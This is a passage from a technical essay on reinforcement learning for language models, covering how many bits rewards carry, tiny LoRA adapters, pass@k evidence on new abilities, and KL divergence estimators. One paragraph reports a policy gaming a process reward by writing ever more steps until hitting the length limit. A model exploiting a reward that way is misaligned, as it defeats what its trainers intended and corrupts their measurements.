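Some of Thinking Machines' own results are hard to explain by storage capacity. Training on MATH went worse with adapters only on the attention layers, which move information between tokens, than with adapters only on the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a network's weights. But even at rank 1, adapters on the attention layers alone would have about a million parameters, enough to store 2 million bits, or six times what the rewards could deliver. Thinking Machines attributes the difference to optimization,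 arguing that training through adapters resembles full fine-tuning only if they cover the layers that contribute most to the gradient.

Extra capacity can even make training fail. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained several kinds of adapter with GRPO and found that LoRA was stable at low ranks but failed abruptly as the rank rose. Two other kinds, which constrain weight changes differently, stayed stable over a wider range of settings while training less than 0.6% of the model's parameters. A shortage of capacity can't explain LoRA's failure, because raising the rank adds capacity. Thinking Machines saw no such collapse, perhaps because they tuned the learning rate separately for each condition, while Kazakov and Javat used a common protocol.

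A more direct test holds the algorithm fixed and varies how much information the reward can carry. Gernitis did this with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 student project at Stanford. The outcome reward was a single right-or-wrong verdict. For the process reward, a separate model scored the plausibility of each reasoning step. The distillation reward compared the log-probabilities that the student and a larger model, Qwen3-8B, gave each token. Gernitis ran each reward at five LoRA ranks and with full fine-tuning, three times each, for 54 runs. The untrained model solved 37.5% of the test problems.

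| Reward | Rewards per rollout | Rank 1 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | one | 55.0% | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| Process (best checkpoint) | one per step | 46.7% | 51.0% | 48.3% |
| Distillation | one per token | 42.7% | 43.0% | 42.0% |

Richer rewards did not require a higher rank. Gernitis concludes that this falsifies the capacity hypothesis and that the limit lies in optimization. The test set had only 100 problems, so each score is uncertain by about 5 percentage points. A larger problem is that the runs were too short to fill even the smallest adapter. Each run had 100 steps of 16 rollouts, so the outcome reward supplied at most 1,600 bits. A rank-1 adapter for a model of this size has roughly a million parameters, with room for about 2 million bits. The rollouts were at most 1,536 tokens long, so the distillation reward consisted of at most 2.5 million numbers.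 If each number had carried a full bit of new information, which is unlikely because most tokens are so predictable, the adapter would have been about full by the end. The capacity hypothesis therefore also predicts little or no effect of rank in this experiment, so the result can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The same table better supports a different claim, that a reward with more bits need not teach more of what the trainer wants. Distillation had the richest signal and produced the smallest gain. It rewarded resemblance to the larger model, and accuracy improved only as a by-product. The process reward did even worse in the end, with accuracy falling to zero at every rank. Its scoring model was not given the correct answers, and each extra step could increase the reward, so the policy wrote more and more steps until it reached the length limit without giving an answer.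 Gernitis traces the start of the collapse to how the code summed the step rewards, which made the advantages about nine times as large as those of the other two rewards.

A personal project, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, tested the bit count on a much simpler task. A small network had to learn one hidden number between 1 and N. When training showed it the number, it learned in two episodes for every N. With only a right-or-wrong reward, it took 19 episodes for N = 10, 129 for N = 100 and 599 for N = 500. The project presents this as confirmation that the reward carries 1 bit per episode. But at a full bit per episode, learning would be much faster, since seven yes/no questions that each halve the remaining range can identify a number between 1 and 100. A policy that guesses one number at a time can't ask such questions, and random guessing needs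 100 attempts on average, which is not far from 129. The result fits h(p), which is only 0.08 bits at a pass rate of 1%, rather than 1 bit.

The author also tried rewarding guesses for being close, which carries more information. With this reward, the network needed 7,004 episodes to converge for N = 10 and hadn't converged after 10,000 for the larger values. The author attributes this to reward hacking, which seems doubtful if the reward was highest at the hidden number itself. Near misses may have earned almost as much as hits, making the gradient toward the hidden number weak. An attempt to repeat the study with language models and LoRA failed, as only 3 of 120 runs converged.

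### Thirteen parameters

Even a rank-1 adapter has far more parameters than the gains require, at least on some mathematics problems. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, which can shrink an adapter to a single trained number. It takes the main directions in which each frozen matrix already acts, mixes them using fixed random matrices, and trains only the weights of the mixture. Many layers can share the same weights. Training 13 numbers with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, and training 120 raised it to 95%.

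The adapter's thirteen 16-bit numbers hold at most 208 bits, so everything the trained model has that the original lacks must fit into 208 bits. This limit doesn't depend on an estimate of how many bits each parameter can store. Training used 7,500 problems, four rollouts per problem and three passes over the data, so at one bit per rollout the rewards could have delivered up to 90,000 bits. Schulman's rule of thumb is that LoRA works well when the adapter has more parameters than there are bits to learn. By that rule, this adapter should have failed if there were 90,000 bits to learn. One bit per rollout is a valid ceiling, but it overstates what the model had to retain by a factor of more than 400.

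It is less certain how much reasoning those bits taught. The untrained model scores 76% on GSM8K in this experiment but 88.2% in another of the paper's tables, whose baselines come from earlier work. A 12-point difference without any training suggests that the prompt, the answer format or the scoring strongly affects the result, and some of the gain may come from these. In the second, more demanding set-up, training 13 parameters on hard MATH problems raised the average over six benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training 196 parameters raised it to 53.2%, and full fine-tuning raised it to 55.2%. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and training fewer than five barely helped them. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by giving longer answers. They caution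 that all their results concern mathematics.

A change this small also limits how much a model can overfit. By a textbook result in learning theory, if b bits describe everything training changed, then with probability 1 − δ the accuracy on n training problems exceeds the accuracy on new problems of the same kind by at most

√((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

For b = 208, n = 7,500 and 95% confidence, this comes to 10 percentage points. For a rank-1 adapter with 6 million bits, the formula gives far more than 100 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to obtain guarantees of this type. The guarantee holds only if the starting model had not already seen the training problems. This is uncertain for Qwen models, which could recite parts of a public benchmark.

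### Why a few bits can change so much

Suppose a model has 1,024 approaches to a type of problem and uses each equally often. One approach works 90% of the time and the others 10%. The model starts with a pass rate just above 10%, and it would reach 90% by always using the good approach. Picking one approach out of 1,024 takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, whether the training set has a hundred problems or a million. Memorising answers, however, takes more bits for each problem. If each problem had 1,024 possible answers, a 208-bit adapter would be full after 20 problems. So the adapter's 13 numbers can't store the answers to a larger training set, though they could bring out answers that the base model had memorised.

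At the start, a verdict in this example has an entropy of 0.47 bits, but nearly all of that comes from chance in the individual attempt. Only about 0.0025 bits concern which approach is the good one. At that rate, the 10 bits take about 4,000 rollouts, or eight steps at R1-Zero's 512 rollouts per step. A learner that concentrated on approaches that had already succeeded would need fewer rollouts, and one with a small learning rate would take longer to act on the information. Large gains within ten steps are therefore compatible with each verdict carrying very little information about which approach is good, provided the model already has a good approach and the update can strengthen it on all problems at once.

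The essay that replied to Ord and Patel claims that the reward's few bits all bear on the task. It also makes an argument about noise, comparing reinforcement learning with the last phase of pre-training, when trainers lower the learning rate and the loss drops quickly. According to the essay, random variation in the updates had prevented finer improvements, and the lower rate averages it out. In pre-training the benefit spreads over everything the model predicts, while a reward concentrates it on one task. This would explain why the gains are large but uneven across tasks. But the essay doesn't measure the noise in either kind of training.

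Morris and colleagues have some data that fit. When they trained the same tiny adapters on written solutions, the 13-parameter adapter reached 83%, compared with 91% under reinforcement learning, and the 120-parameter adapter reached only 84%. They hypothesize that supervised training has to store the wording along with the method, because nothing in a solution marks which parts matter. With a reward, features that go with success accumulate over many rollouts, and the rest cancels out. But the comparison changes the source of the text as well as the training signal. The solutions came from outside the model, so the adapter also had to cope with unfamiliar wording, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training on the model's own outputs might go differently.

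*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* makes a more controlled comparison, using a model that writes summaries and a fixed set of human judgments about which of two summaries is better. Training the model directly on those pairs gave summaries that GPT-4o preferred to human-written ones 49.7% of the time, and a second pass over the data raised this to 52.2%. The other method trained a reward model on the same judgments, used it to rank 25 new summaries per prompt, and then trained the summarizer on the best and worst of them. This reached 56.1%, with the same loss function and as many gradient steps as the first pass. The reward model can't have contained any information about human preferences that wasn't in the judgments. The paper favors the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so learning a judge first narrows the search to policies that some simple judge would consider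 best. If so, the value of a bit depends on how much searching remains, and a bit count doesn't measure that.

Ord, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, guesses that the shortage of bits will limit the breadth of what models learn and not the depth, and he cites DeepMind's early game-playing agents as support. Training on one Atari game usually made an agent worse at learning another, and an agent with superhuman ability at Go couldn't play tic-tac-toe against a child. But those agents started from nothing, while a language model starts with whatever breadth pre-training gave it, so the comparison supports the weaker prediction that reinforcement learning will add few abilities beyond those the trainers aim at. The experiments with tiny adapters can't test this prediction because they used only mathematics for training and evaluation.

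### Selection or new ability?

If reinforcement learning mainly selects among things the base model can already do, the base model should solve the same problems as the fine-tuned model when it has enough attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem with pass rate p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

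Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model has pass rates of 0.30 on problem A and 0.02 on problem B. Averaged over the two problems, its pass@1 is 0.16 and its pass@256 is above 0.99. If training raises A's pass rate to 0.90 and lowers B's to 0.001, average pass@1 rises to 0.45 and average pass@256 falls to 0.61.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with mathematics models of up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models scored higher at small k, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at k = 128. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

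Lucky guesses could inflate such results, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution was sound. Luck is also an unlikely explanation for the programming results, because a program can hardly pass all its tests by chance. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model was quite likely to write the trained model's answers, though they checked this on only two problems. Training a model to imitate a stronger one, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k they tested. They conclude that current reinforcement learning methods keep reasoning within the limits of the base model, but leave open whether much longer training would change this. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly reports that training altered the distribution of outputs without reshaping the model's internal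 representations of arithmetic errors.

Among the replies, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) has the most direct counterevidence. After each pass through the training data, it retested the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. A non-trivial fraction became solvable, including on a benchmark outside the training set. Overall pass@256 could still fall because the model stopped solving other problems, which the paper attributes to training for too long. Chance accounts for some of the newly solved problems, since a problem with a pass rate of 1 in 500 has a 60% probability of showing no success in 256 attempts. To show new ability, the trained model would have to solve more of these problems than the base model does in a second set of attempts. But chance doesn't explain why pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base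 model's when updates were restricted to problems with no success in eight attempts.

The dispute is partly about what counts as an ability being "already there". A language model gives every answer some probability above zero, so the question is how small that probability is. A success at a pass rate of 1 in 256 carries 8 bits of surprise, and pass@256 mostly misses anything much rarer. A run with R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts could sample one-in-a-million behaviors and reinforce them.

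Selecting for steps that the model already sometimes gets right can also look like a new ability to solve whole problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes the model better at sub-tasks it can sometimes solve, which lets it build chains of reasoning that the base model didn't produce. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It solves the whole problem about 6 times in a million, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 35% of the time.

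This only works if the model can combine the steps, and the evidence on that conflicts. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills, often to above 69% accuracy, and found that they mostly failed on problems that required two skills at once. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems in which each part needs the result of the one before. If supervised training had included some two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples it brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the parts separately. The paper notes that this is in tension with earlier work, in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills they already had. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based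 LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the question unresolved and suggests that the answer depends on the task. Where the base model already succeeds, reinforcement learning would select among behaviors the model already has, and at the edge of the model's ability it would possibly produce new ones.

A single score can't separate these cases. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting how often the base model solves each problem and which problems the trained model can no longer solve. In its own experiments, the average gain in pass@1 didn't show that most of the proposed method's advantage came from not losing problems that the base model could solve only occasionally.

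## How is the divergence between consecutive policies measured?

A tiny adapter limits how much a whole training run can store. To measure how far a single update moved the model, training software instead logs the step divergence between the old policy and the new one. Two logs of the same update can differ by a factor of 10,000 just because one records the divergence per token and the other per answer.

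### Tokens and whole answers

For one prompt x, the divergence over whole answers is

KL(old‖new) = Σ π_old(y | x) log [π_old(y | x) / π_new(y | x)],

summed over every possible answer y. KL(new‖old) swaps the two policies. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that the sum has infinitely many terms, so for neural language models people have to estimate it from samples.

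Because an answer's probability is a product of next-token probabilities, its logarithm is a sum, which leads to the chain rule:

KL(old‖new) over answers = the average, over answers written by the old policy, of Σₜ KL(old‖new) at position t.

The term for position t compares the two policies' distributions over the next token, given the same prompt and earlier tokens. Those earlier tokens must be sampled from the policy named first in the divergence, which is the old policy in KL(old‖new). If they were sampled from the new policy, the sum of the terms would no longer equal KL(old‖new) over answers.

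A small divergence per token adds up to a large one over a long answer. For example, a divergence of 0.0005 nats per token, which corresponds to token probabilities typically shifting by about 3%, adds up to 5 nats over a 10,000-token answer. An answer sampled from the old policy is then typically about e⁵, or 150, times less likely under the new policy. The lost probability has gone to other answers, which may differ from the old ones only in wording.

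Differences in answer length within a batch also complicate the measurement, because a researcher could reasonably log any of three averages as "KL". Suppose one answer has 100 tokens and averages 0.01 nats per token, while another has 10,000 tokens and averages 0.0005. Their totals are 1 and 5 nats, so the mean per answer is 3 nats. The mean over all 10,100 tokens is about 0.0006 nats, and the mean of the two per-token averages is about 0.005.

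### Three estimators

Suppose the old policy has produced some samples, either tokens or whole answers, and let r = π_new/π_old be the ratio of the new to the old probability of a sample. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three quantities that one can average over such samples to estimate KL(old‖new):

k1 = −log r

k2 = ½ (log r)²

k3 = (r − 1) − log r

The average of k1 is the divergence by definition, so k1 is unbiased, but its individual values are often negative and mostly cancel out. k2 is never negative. Its bias is small when the policies are close, because its average and the true divergence are then both close to the Fisher approximation, ½ δᵀFδ. k3 adds r − 1 to k1. This adds no bias, because r averages exactly 1 over samples from the old policy. The result is never negative, because log r never exceeds r − 1.

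The two-outcome update from the worked example raised the pass rate from 0.25 to 0.287, which gives a true KL(old‖new) of 0.0034 nats.

| | Correct rollout | Incorrect rollout | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.137 | 0.050 | 0.0034 | 0.081 |
| k2 | 0.0094 | 0.0013 | 0.0033 | 0.0035 |
| k3 | 0.0099 | 0.0012 | 0.0034 | 0.0037 |

A single k1 value has a standard deviation 24 times the divergence it estimates. In a fresh group of four rollouts from the old policy, two or more are correct 26% of the time, which makes the k1 estimate negative. Some logs report k1. For example, in logging documentation on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, "policykl" is the mean of the old log-probabilities minus the new ones. Sampling noise alone can make these logged values negative.

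Schulman tests the estimators on two bell curves with a true divergence of 0.005. The standard deviation of one sample is 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3, so getting within about 10% of the true value would take around 40,000 samples with k1 and around 200 with k3. When the divergence is 0.5, k1 is only slightly noisier than the others (2 times the true value, against 1.7 for k3), and the bias of k2 grows from 0.2% to 25%. Schulman concludes that k3 appears to be strictly better than k2.

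k3 loses its advantage when the divergence is large, as it easily can be for a whole answer. If log r follows a bell curve and the divergence is 5 nats, one k1 sample has a standard deviation of 3.2 nats and one k3 sample a standard deviation of about 148, because a few rare answers have enormous ratios.

Amini and colleagues observed this in practice. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews and estimated the divergence of the tuned model from the original over 512 prompts. With one sample per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. They attribute k3's low average to numerical instability. The samples may also have missed some of the rare answers whose huge ratios keep k3 unbiased. The usual remedy is to apply the formula to each token and add up the results, as *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) does for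 both k1 and k3. The chain rule guarantees that the sum still has the right average, and the ratio for a single token is seldom far from 1.

An estimator can measure divergence accurately and still fail as part of the training objective. Many trainers penalise divergence from the starting model. If they put k1 directly into the loss, its gradient averages zero, so the penalty has no effect on average. *A Comedy of Estimators* examined k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss. Only k1 in the reward gave an unbiased gradient, and two of the other three combinations led to instability or collapse. These problems don't affect the use of k1 and k3 to measure an update that has already happened.

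### Which rollouts each direction needs

After an update, the trainer still has the rollouts sampled from the old policy, along with their old log-probabilities. One forward pass through the updated network gives their new log-probabilities, without generating any text. Because the rollouts come from the old policy, they can be used to estimate KL(old‖new).

KL(new‖old) needs answers from the new policy. The next training step generates such answers anyway, so a trainer that keeps a copy of the old weights can score them under both policies. The alternative is to reweight the stored rollouts. Schulman gives the formula

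r log r − (r − 1),

which averages to KL(new‖old) over samples from the old policy. In the two-outcome example it gives 0.0035 nats, the correct value. Amini and colleagues use the same idea for a different purpose, estimating the divergence from a reference model with rollouts from a slightly outdated policy.

Reweighting becomes unreliable for long answers. If the step divergence is 5 nats per answer and log r is normally distributed, the weights are so uneven that about 22,000 stored rollouts are only as informative as one fresh rollout. Applying the formula token by token avoids the extreme weights, but it compares next-token distributions after text that the old policy wrote. By the chain rule, the result is not the divergence over whole answers, though the error is small for small steps.

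It is easy to get the direction wrong without noticing. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that k3 is unbiased only if the tokens come from the distribution the user declares as the sampling distribution. Otherwise the result is still non-negative but estimates neither direction. In the two-outcome example, swapping the policies in k3 while keeping the old policy's samples gives 0.0032, while the divergences in the two directions are 0.0034 and 0.0035. This error hardly matters here, but it grows with the step, as does the gap between the two directions, which matters for choosing which one to report.

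Stored rollouts can also exaggerate the divergence if they are the ones that produced the update. Suppose a policy chooses uniformly among a million answers, samples one, and the update doubles that answer's probability. Rescoring the rollout gives r = 2 and a k3 value of 0.31 nats. The actual KL(old‖new) is 0.0000003 nats, because the other 999,999 answers barely changed. Real networks share their weights between answers, so the exaggeration should be much milder, but using a few old rollouts kept out of the update would avoid it entirely.

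### Using the whole next-token distribution

The estimators above look only at the token that the policy happened to choose. But a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each position, so one can calculate the divergence between the two next-token distributions exactly:

Σⱼ π_old(j) log [π_old(j) / π_new(j)], over all tokens j in the vocabulary.

Adding these exact terms along a sampled answer gives what Amini and colleagues call a Rao–Blackwellized estimator, named after a general method for reducing sampling noise. It has the right average, it can't be negative, and they prove that its variance is never higher than that of k1. Noise remains only because the exact terms depend on the text of the sampled answer. On the movie reviews, the estimator reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11, about the same reduction as doubling the number of samples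 would give.

The extra arithmetic is small compared with running the network, but memory is a problem. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 10,000-token answer needs a billion probabilities for each policy, whereas k1 needs 10,000. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) proposes calculating the terms exactly for the k most likely tokens, then drawing one token from the rest and weighting its term to represent all of them. This estimate is unbiased for any k. Leaving out the rest introduces a bias but also removes some noise, and in the paper's synthetic test of gradient error, this simpler version did better when there were few samples.

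### A limit on the step

The step divergence was first used in reinforcement learning as a safety limit, years before anyone fine-tuned language models this way. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) trained simulated robots and Atari players. The trainer has data only from the old policy, so it evaluates a proposed new policy with a surrogate, L, which assumes that the new policy would encounter the same situations as the old one. The surrogate is accurate for very small changes but becomes unreliable as the change grows, and its gradient can't be used to determine how large a change is too large.

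Schulman and colleagues extended an earlier result by Kakade and Langford to prove a lower bound:

performance of the new policy ≥ L − C · max KL(old‖new),

where the maximum is over all situations and C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)². Here ε is the largest advantage in absolute value, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. If an update raises the right-hand side, true performance can't fall. But the bound is very cautious. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is about 39,600, so a divergence of 0.0001 nats already takes 4 off the guaranteed performance. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty of this size would make steps very small. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, instead maximises the surrogate while keeping the average KL(old‖new) below a chosen limit δ. The set of policies within the limit is the trust region.

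*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) limits KL(new‖old) to at most δ, which it calls the "step size". It averages this KL over states the old policy visited, so by the chain rule the average isn't the divergence between whole trajectories in either direction.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO takes its clipping. One version of PPO penalizes divergence between the old and new policies and adjusts the penalty to keep the divergence near a target. After each update, it computes the mean KL(old‖new), halves the penalty's weight if the result is below the target divided by 1.5, and doubles it if the result is above 1.5 times the target. The paper found that this version performed worse than clipping and included it as a baseline. Clipping can still allow a large step, so the implementation in OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*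 stops taking gradient steps on a batch once the mean divergence passes a threshold.

These methods were designed to control the divergence, not to measure learning. When an algorithm adjusts a penalty to keep the divergence near a target, a logged value near that target mostly shows that the adjustment works. The algorithm would keep adjusting the penalty to reach the same target even if the rewards were random.

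### What sets the size of the divergence

Without such a controller, the size of the divergence still depends heavily on choices the trainer makes. One idealised update makes this easy to calculate. Let the new policy be the old one with each answer's probability reweighted according to its advantage A:

π_new(y) = π_old(y) · exp(ηA(y)) / Z,

where η sets the strength of the update and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Lambert derives this form as the exact solution when a trainer maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy. Taking the old policy as the reference gives η = 1/β.

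The log-ratio of an answer is now

log r = ηA − log Z.

*Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this relation to set training targets. Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so subtracting the group's mean removes it. Each answer's log-ratio should then differ from the group's mean by η times the difference in reward.

To get the divergence, average −log r over the old policy:

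KL(old‖new) = log Z − η · mean(A).

Z is the old policy's average of exp(ηA), and for small η its logarithm is approximately

log Z ≈ η · mean(A) + ½ η² Var(A).

The terms with the mean cancel, which leaves

KL(old‖new) ≈ ½ η² Var(A).

KL(new‖old) has the same leading term, so the divergence depends on the square of the update strength and on how much the advantages vary between answers.

A 0/1 reward with pass rate p has variance p(1 − p). Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the variance, so the step divergence is about ½ η²p(1 − p). Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, makes the variance 1, so the divergence is about ½ η² whether the prompt is easy or nearly impossible.

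| Pass rate p | Entropy of one verdict, h(p) | Divergence, baseline only | Divergence, with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 bits | 0.125 η² | 0.5 η² |
| 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 0.045 η² | 0.5 η² |
| 0.01 | 0.08 bits | 0.005 η² | 0.5 η² |

When the pass rate p falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the most that a verdict can reveal, h(p), falls by a factor of 12, but the divergence with GRPO's division stays the same. Without the division, the divergence does fall when h(p) falls, but it still doesn't measure information. It falls by a factor of 25 instead of 12, and doubling η quadruples it at any pass rate. Setting each answer's 0/1 reward by a coin toss also gives a variance of ¼, the same as a perfect checker at p = 0.5, so the coin toss moves the policy just as far even though it carries no information.

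The flat ½ η² assumes that ηA is small, but dividing by a small standard deviation can make A large. At p = 0.01, a success has an advantage of nearly 10, so with η = 0.1 the approximation gives 0.005 nats, while the exact values are 0.0071 for KL(old‖new) and 0.0098 for KL(new‖old). At the same p, 85% of groups of 16 contain no success, so all their advantages are zero and they cause no reweighting. The average divergence measured in a real GRPO run can therefore be lower on very hard prompts, even with the division by the standard deviation.

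Ordinary gradient steps also differ from this ideal reweighting. In the one-logit example, if the group's success rate matches p, the update changes θ by αp(1 − p) without the normalisation and by α√(p(1 − p)) with it, where α is the learning rate. The Fisher approximation then gives divergences of ½ α²[p(1 − p)]³ and ½ α²[p(1 − p)]² respectively. As p falls from 0.5 to 0.01, these shrink by factors of about 16,000 and 640. For the same rewards, the divergence can therefore stay constant, fall 25-fold or fall 16,000-fold, depending on the update rule and the normalisation. Adam, the most widely used optimizer, also divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so multiplying all the rewards by ten would hardly change the steps.

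The formula also helps to judge a large reading. If an update only shifted probability from incorrect to correct answers, starting at p = 0.5, it would have to raise the pass rate to 0.99999 in a single step to reach a KL(old‖new) of 5 nats. Real updates don't do this. If a logged value works out to 5 nats per answer, most of it must come from something other than the shift toward correct answers. Some of it may be real change in the policy, including change caused by noise in the sampled rollouts, and some may not reflect any change in the policy.

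### A floor caused by software

Most training systems generate rollouts with a fast inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with a separate training engine, such as FSDP or Megatron. Even with the same weights, the two engines assign slightly different probabilities to the same token because they round numbers differently and add them in a different order. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports clear discrepancies between the two engines, including positions where the most likely token differs.

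This creates a false floor if the trainer takes the old log-probabilities from the inference engine and the new ones from the training engine. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the ratio due to the update from the ratio due to the two engines. In logarithms, the two add up:

log (new, training engine / old, inference engine) = log (new / old, both training engine) + log (old, training engine / old, inference engine).

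The last term is present even if the weights haven't changed. If it is typically 3% per token in either direction, then under k2 it alone contributes ½ × 0.03² = 0.00045 nats per token, or 4.5 nats over a 10,000-token answer, which is nearly all of the 5 nats above. Reducing the learning rate would shrink the update's contribution but not this term, so the logged divergence would level off above zero as the updates got smaller.

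Besides rounding, the table of causes in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes top-p sampling, in which the engine samples only from the most likely tokens that together make up, say, 95% of the probability. If the trainer then scores the tokens against the full distribution, the two distributions can differ by up to log(1/0.95) = 0.051 nats per token, about a hundred times the 0.0005 in the earlier example. Another source is retokenization, where the trainer receives the answer as text and splits it into different tokens from those the engine produced. Finally, in systems that generate and train at the same time, the rollouts may come from outdated weights, so the comparison covers several updates instead of one.

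The floor can also change during training. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which sudden rises in the divergence between the two engines contributed to instability and collapse. A spike in the logged divergence may therefore be a warning sign even if a large update didn't cause it. The mismatch affects training because the gradient formula assumes that the training engine's policy generated the rollouts. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) notes that ignoring the difference biases the gradient.

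That paper proposes changing the number format. Many systems use BF16, which keeps 8 significant binary digits, while FP16 keeps 11 but covers a narrower range of values. According to *FP8-RL* (2026), BF16 rounding errors build up as the engine generates an answer token by token, and using FP16 in both engines substantially reduces the divergence. Other teams rewrite the low-level code so that both engines produce identical results, or correct the gradient by weighting each token by the ratio of the two engines' probabilities.

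If the goal is only to measure the divergence, a simpler method is to score the stored tokens with the training engine both before and after the update. The engine mismatch then drops out of the log-ratio, and the result is zero if the weights haven't changed, provided the scoring is repeatable. The rollouts still come from the inference engine's slightly different distribution, so the estimate isn't exactly unbiased, and the method requires an extra pass through the network. In a system that already logs the mixed comparison, a step with the learning rate set to zero measures the floor set by the mismatch. The trainer would have to repeat that check during the run, since *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* finds that only part of the mismatch stays fixed while the rest changes with the model.

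## Which direction of the divergence should be used?

A trainer who has reliable log-probabilities from before and after an update still has to choose between KL(old‖new) and KL(new‖old). The choice hardly matters for most single updates, but the two values can differ several-fold when an update makes a rare output common or a common output rare.

### Small steps

Let ε be the relative change in an answer's probability, so that π_new = (1 + ε) π_old. An answer that becomes 3% more likely has ε = 0.03. Both policies' probabilities sum to 1, so ε averages exactly zero over answers from the old policy. Taking every average over the old policy,

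KL(old‖new) = mean of −log(1 + ε)

KL(new‖old) = mean of (1 + ε) log(1 + ε).

The factor 1 + ε in the second line turns an average over the old policy into an average over the new one. For small ε, expanding the logarithms gives

KL(old‖new) ≈ ½ mean(ε²) − ⅓ mean(ε³)

KL(new‖old) ≈ ½ mean(ε²) − ⅙ mean(ε³).

The squared terms are identical, and for a small weight change δ they equal the Fisher approximation, ½ δᵀFδ. The directions first differ in the cubic term:

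KL(new‖old) − KL(old‖new) ≈ ⅙ mean(ε³).

Cubing preserves the sign and gives large values more weight. KL(new‖old) is therefore larger when a few answers gain a lot and many lose a little, and KL(old‖new) is larger when a few answers lose a lot.

In the idealised update that multiplies each answer's probability by exp(ηA) and renormalises, ε is about η(A − mean A). The gap is then

KL(new‖old) − KL(old‖new) ≈ (η³/6) × mean of (A − mean A)³.

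That last average is the third central moment of the advantage, which measures how lopsided the advantages are. For a 0/1 reward with only a baseline subtracted, it equals p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). It is positive when successes are the minority, zero at p = 0.5 and negative above that.

The worked example, in which the pass rate rose from 0.25 to 0.287, is a reweighting of this kind with η = 0.1875. The formula gives a gap of 0.0001 nats, which matches the difference between the exact values, 0.0035 and 0.0034. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, makes the advantages far more lopsided on hard prompts. At p = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the exact values were 0.0098 for KL(new‖old) and 0.0071 for KL(old‖new), a gap of 0.0027. The formula gives only 0.0016, because the probability of a success changes too much for the cubic term alone to approximate the gap well.

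The two directions can be nearly equal even when the divergence is large. If log(π_new/π_old) follows a bell curve over sampled answers, they are equal whatever the size of the divergence. An update that slightly shifts the wording at thousands of token positions could reach 5 nats per answer with almost no difference between the two directions.

### A large step

Suppose an update raises the pass rate from 0.01 to 0.5 and leaves the relative probabilities within the successes and within the failures unchanged. In nats:

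| | From successes | From failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(new‖old) | 1.96 | −0.34 | 1.61 |
| KL(old‖new) | −0.04 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

The Fisher approximation would give 0.10 for both.

Successes became fifty times more likely, but this barely affects KL(old‖new), because the old policy hardly ever produced one. Nearly all of its value comes from failures becoming about half as likely. If the pass rate had started at one in a million, KL(new‖old) would be 6.2 nats and KL(old‖new) only 0.69. In this example, KL(old‖new) can't exceed log 2, or 0.693 nats, however improbable success was at first.

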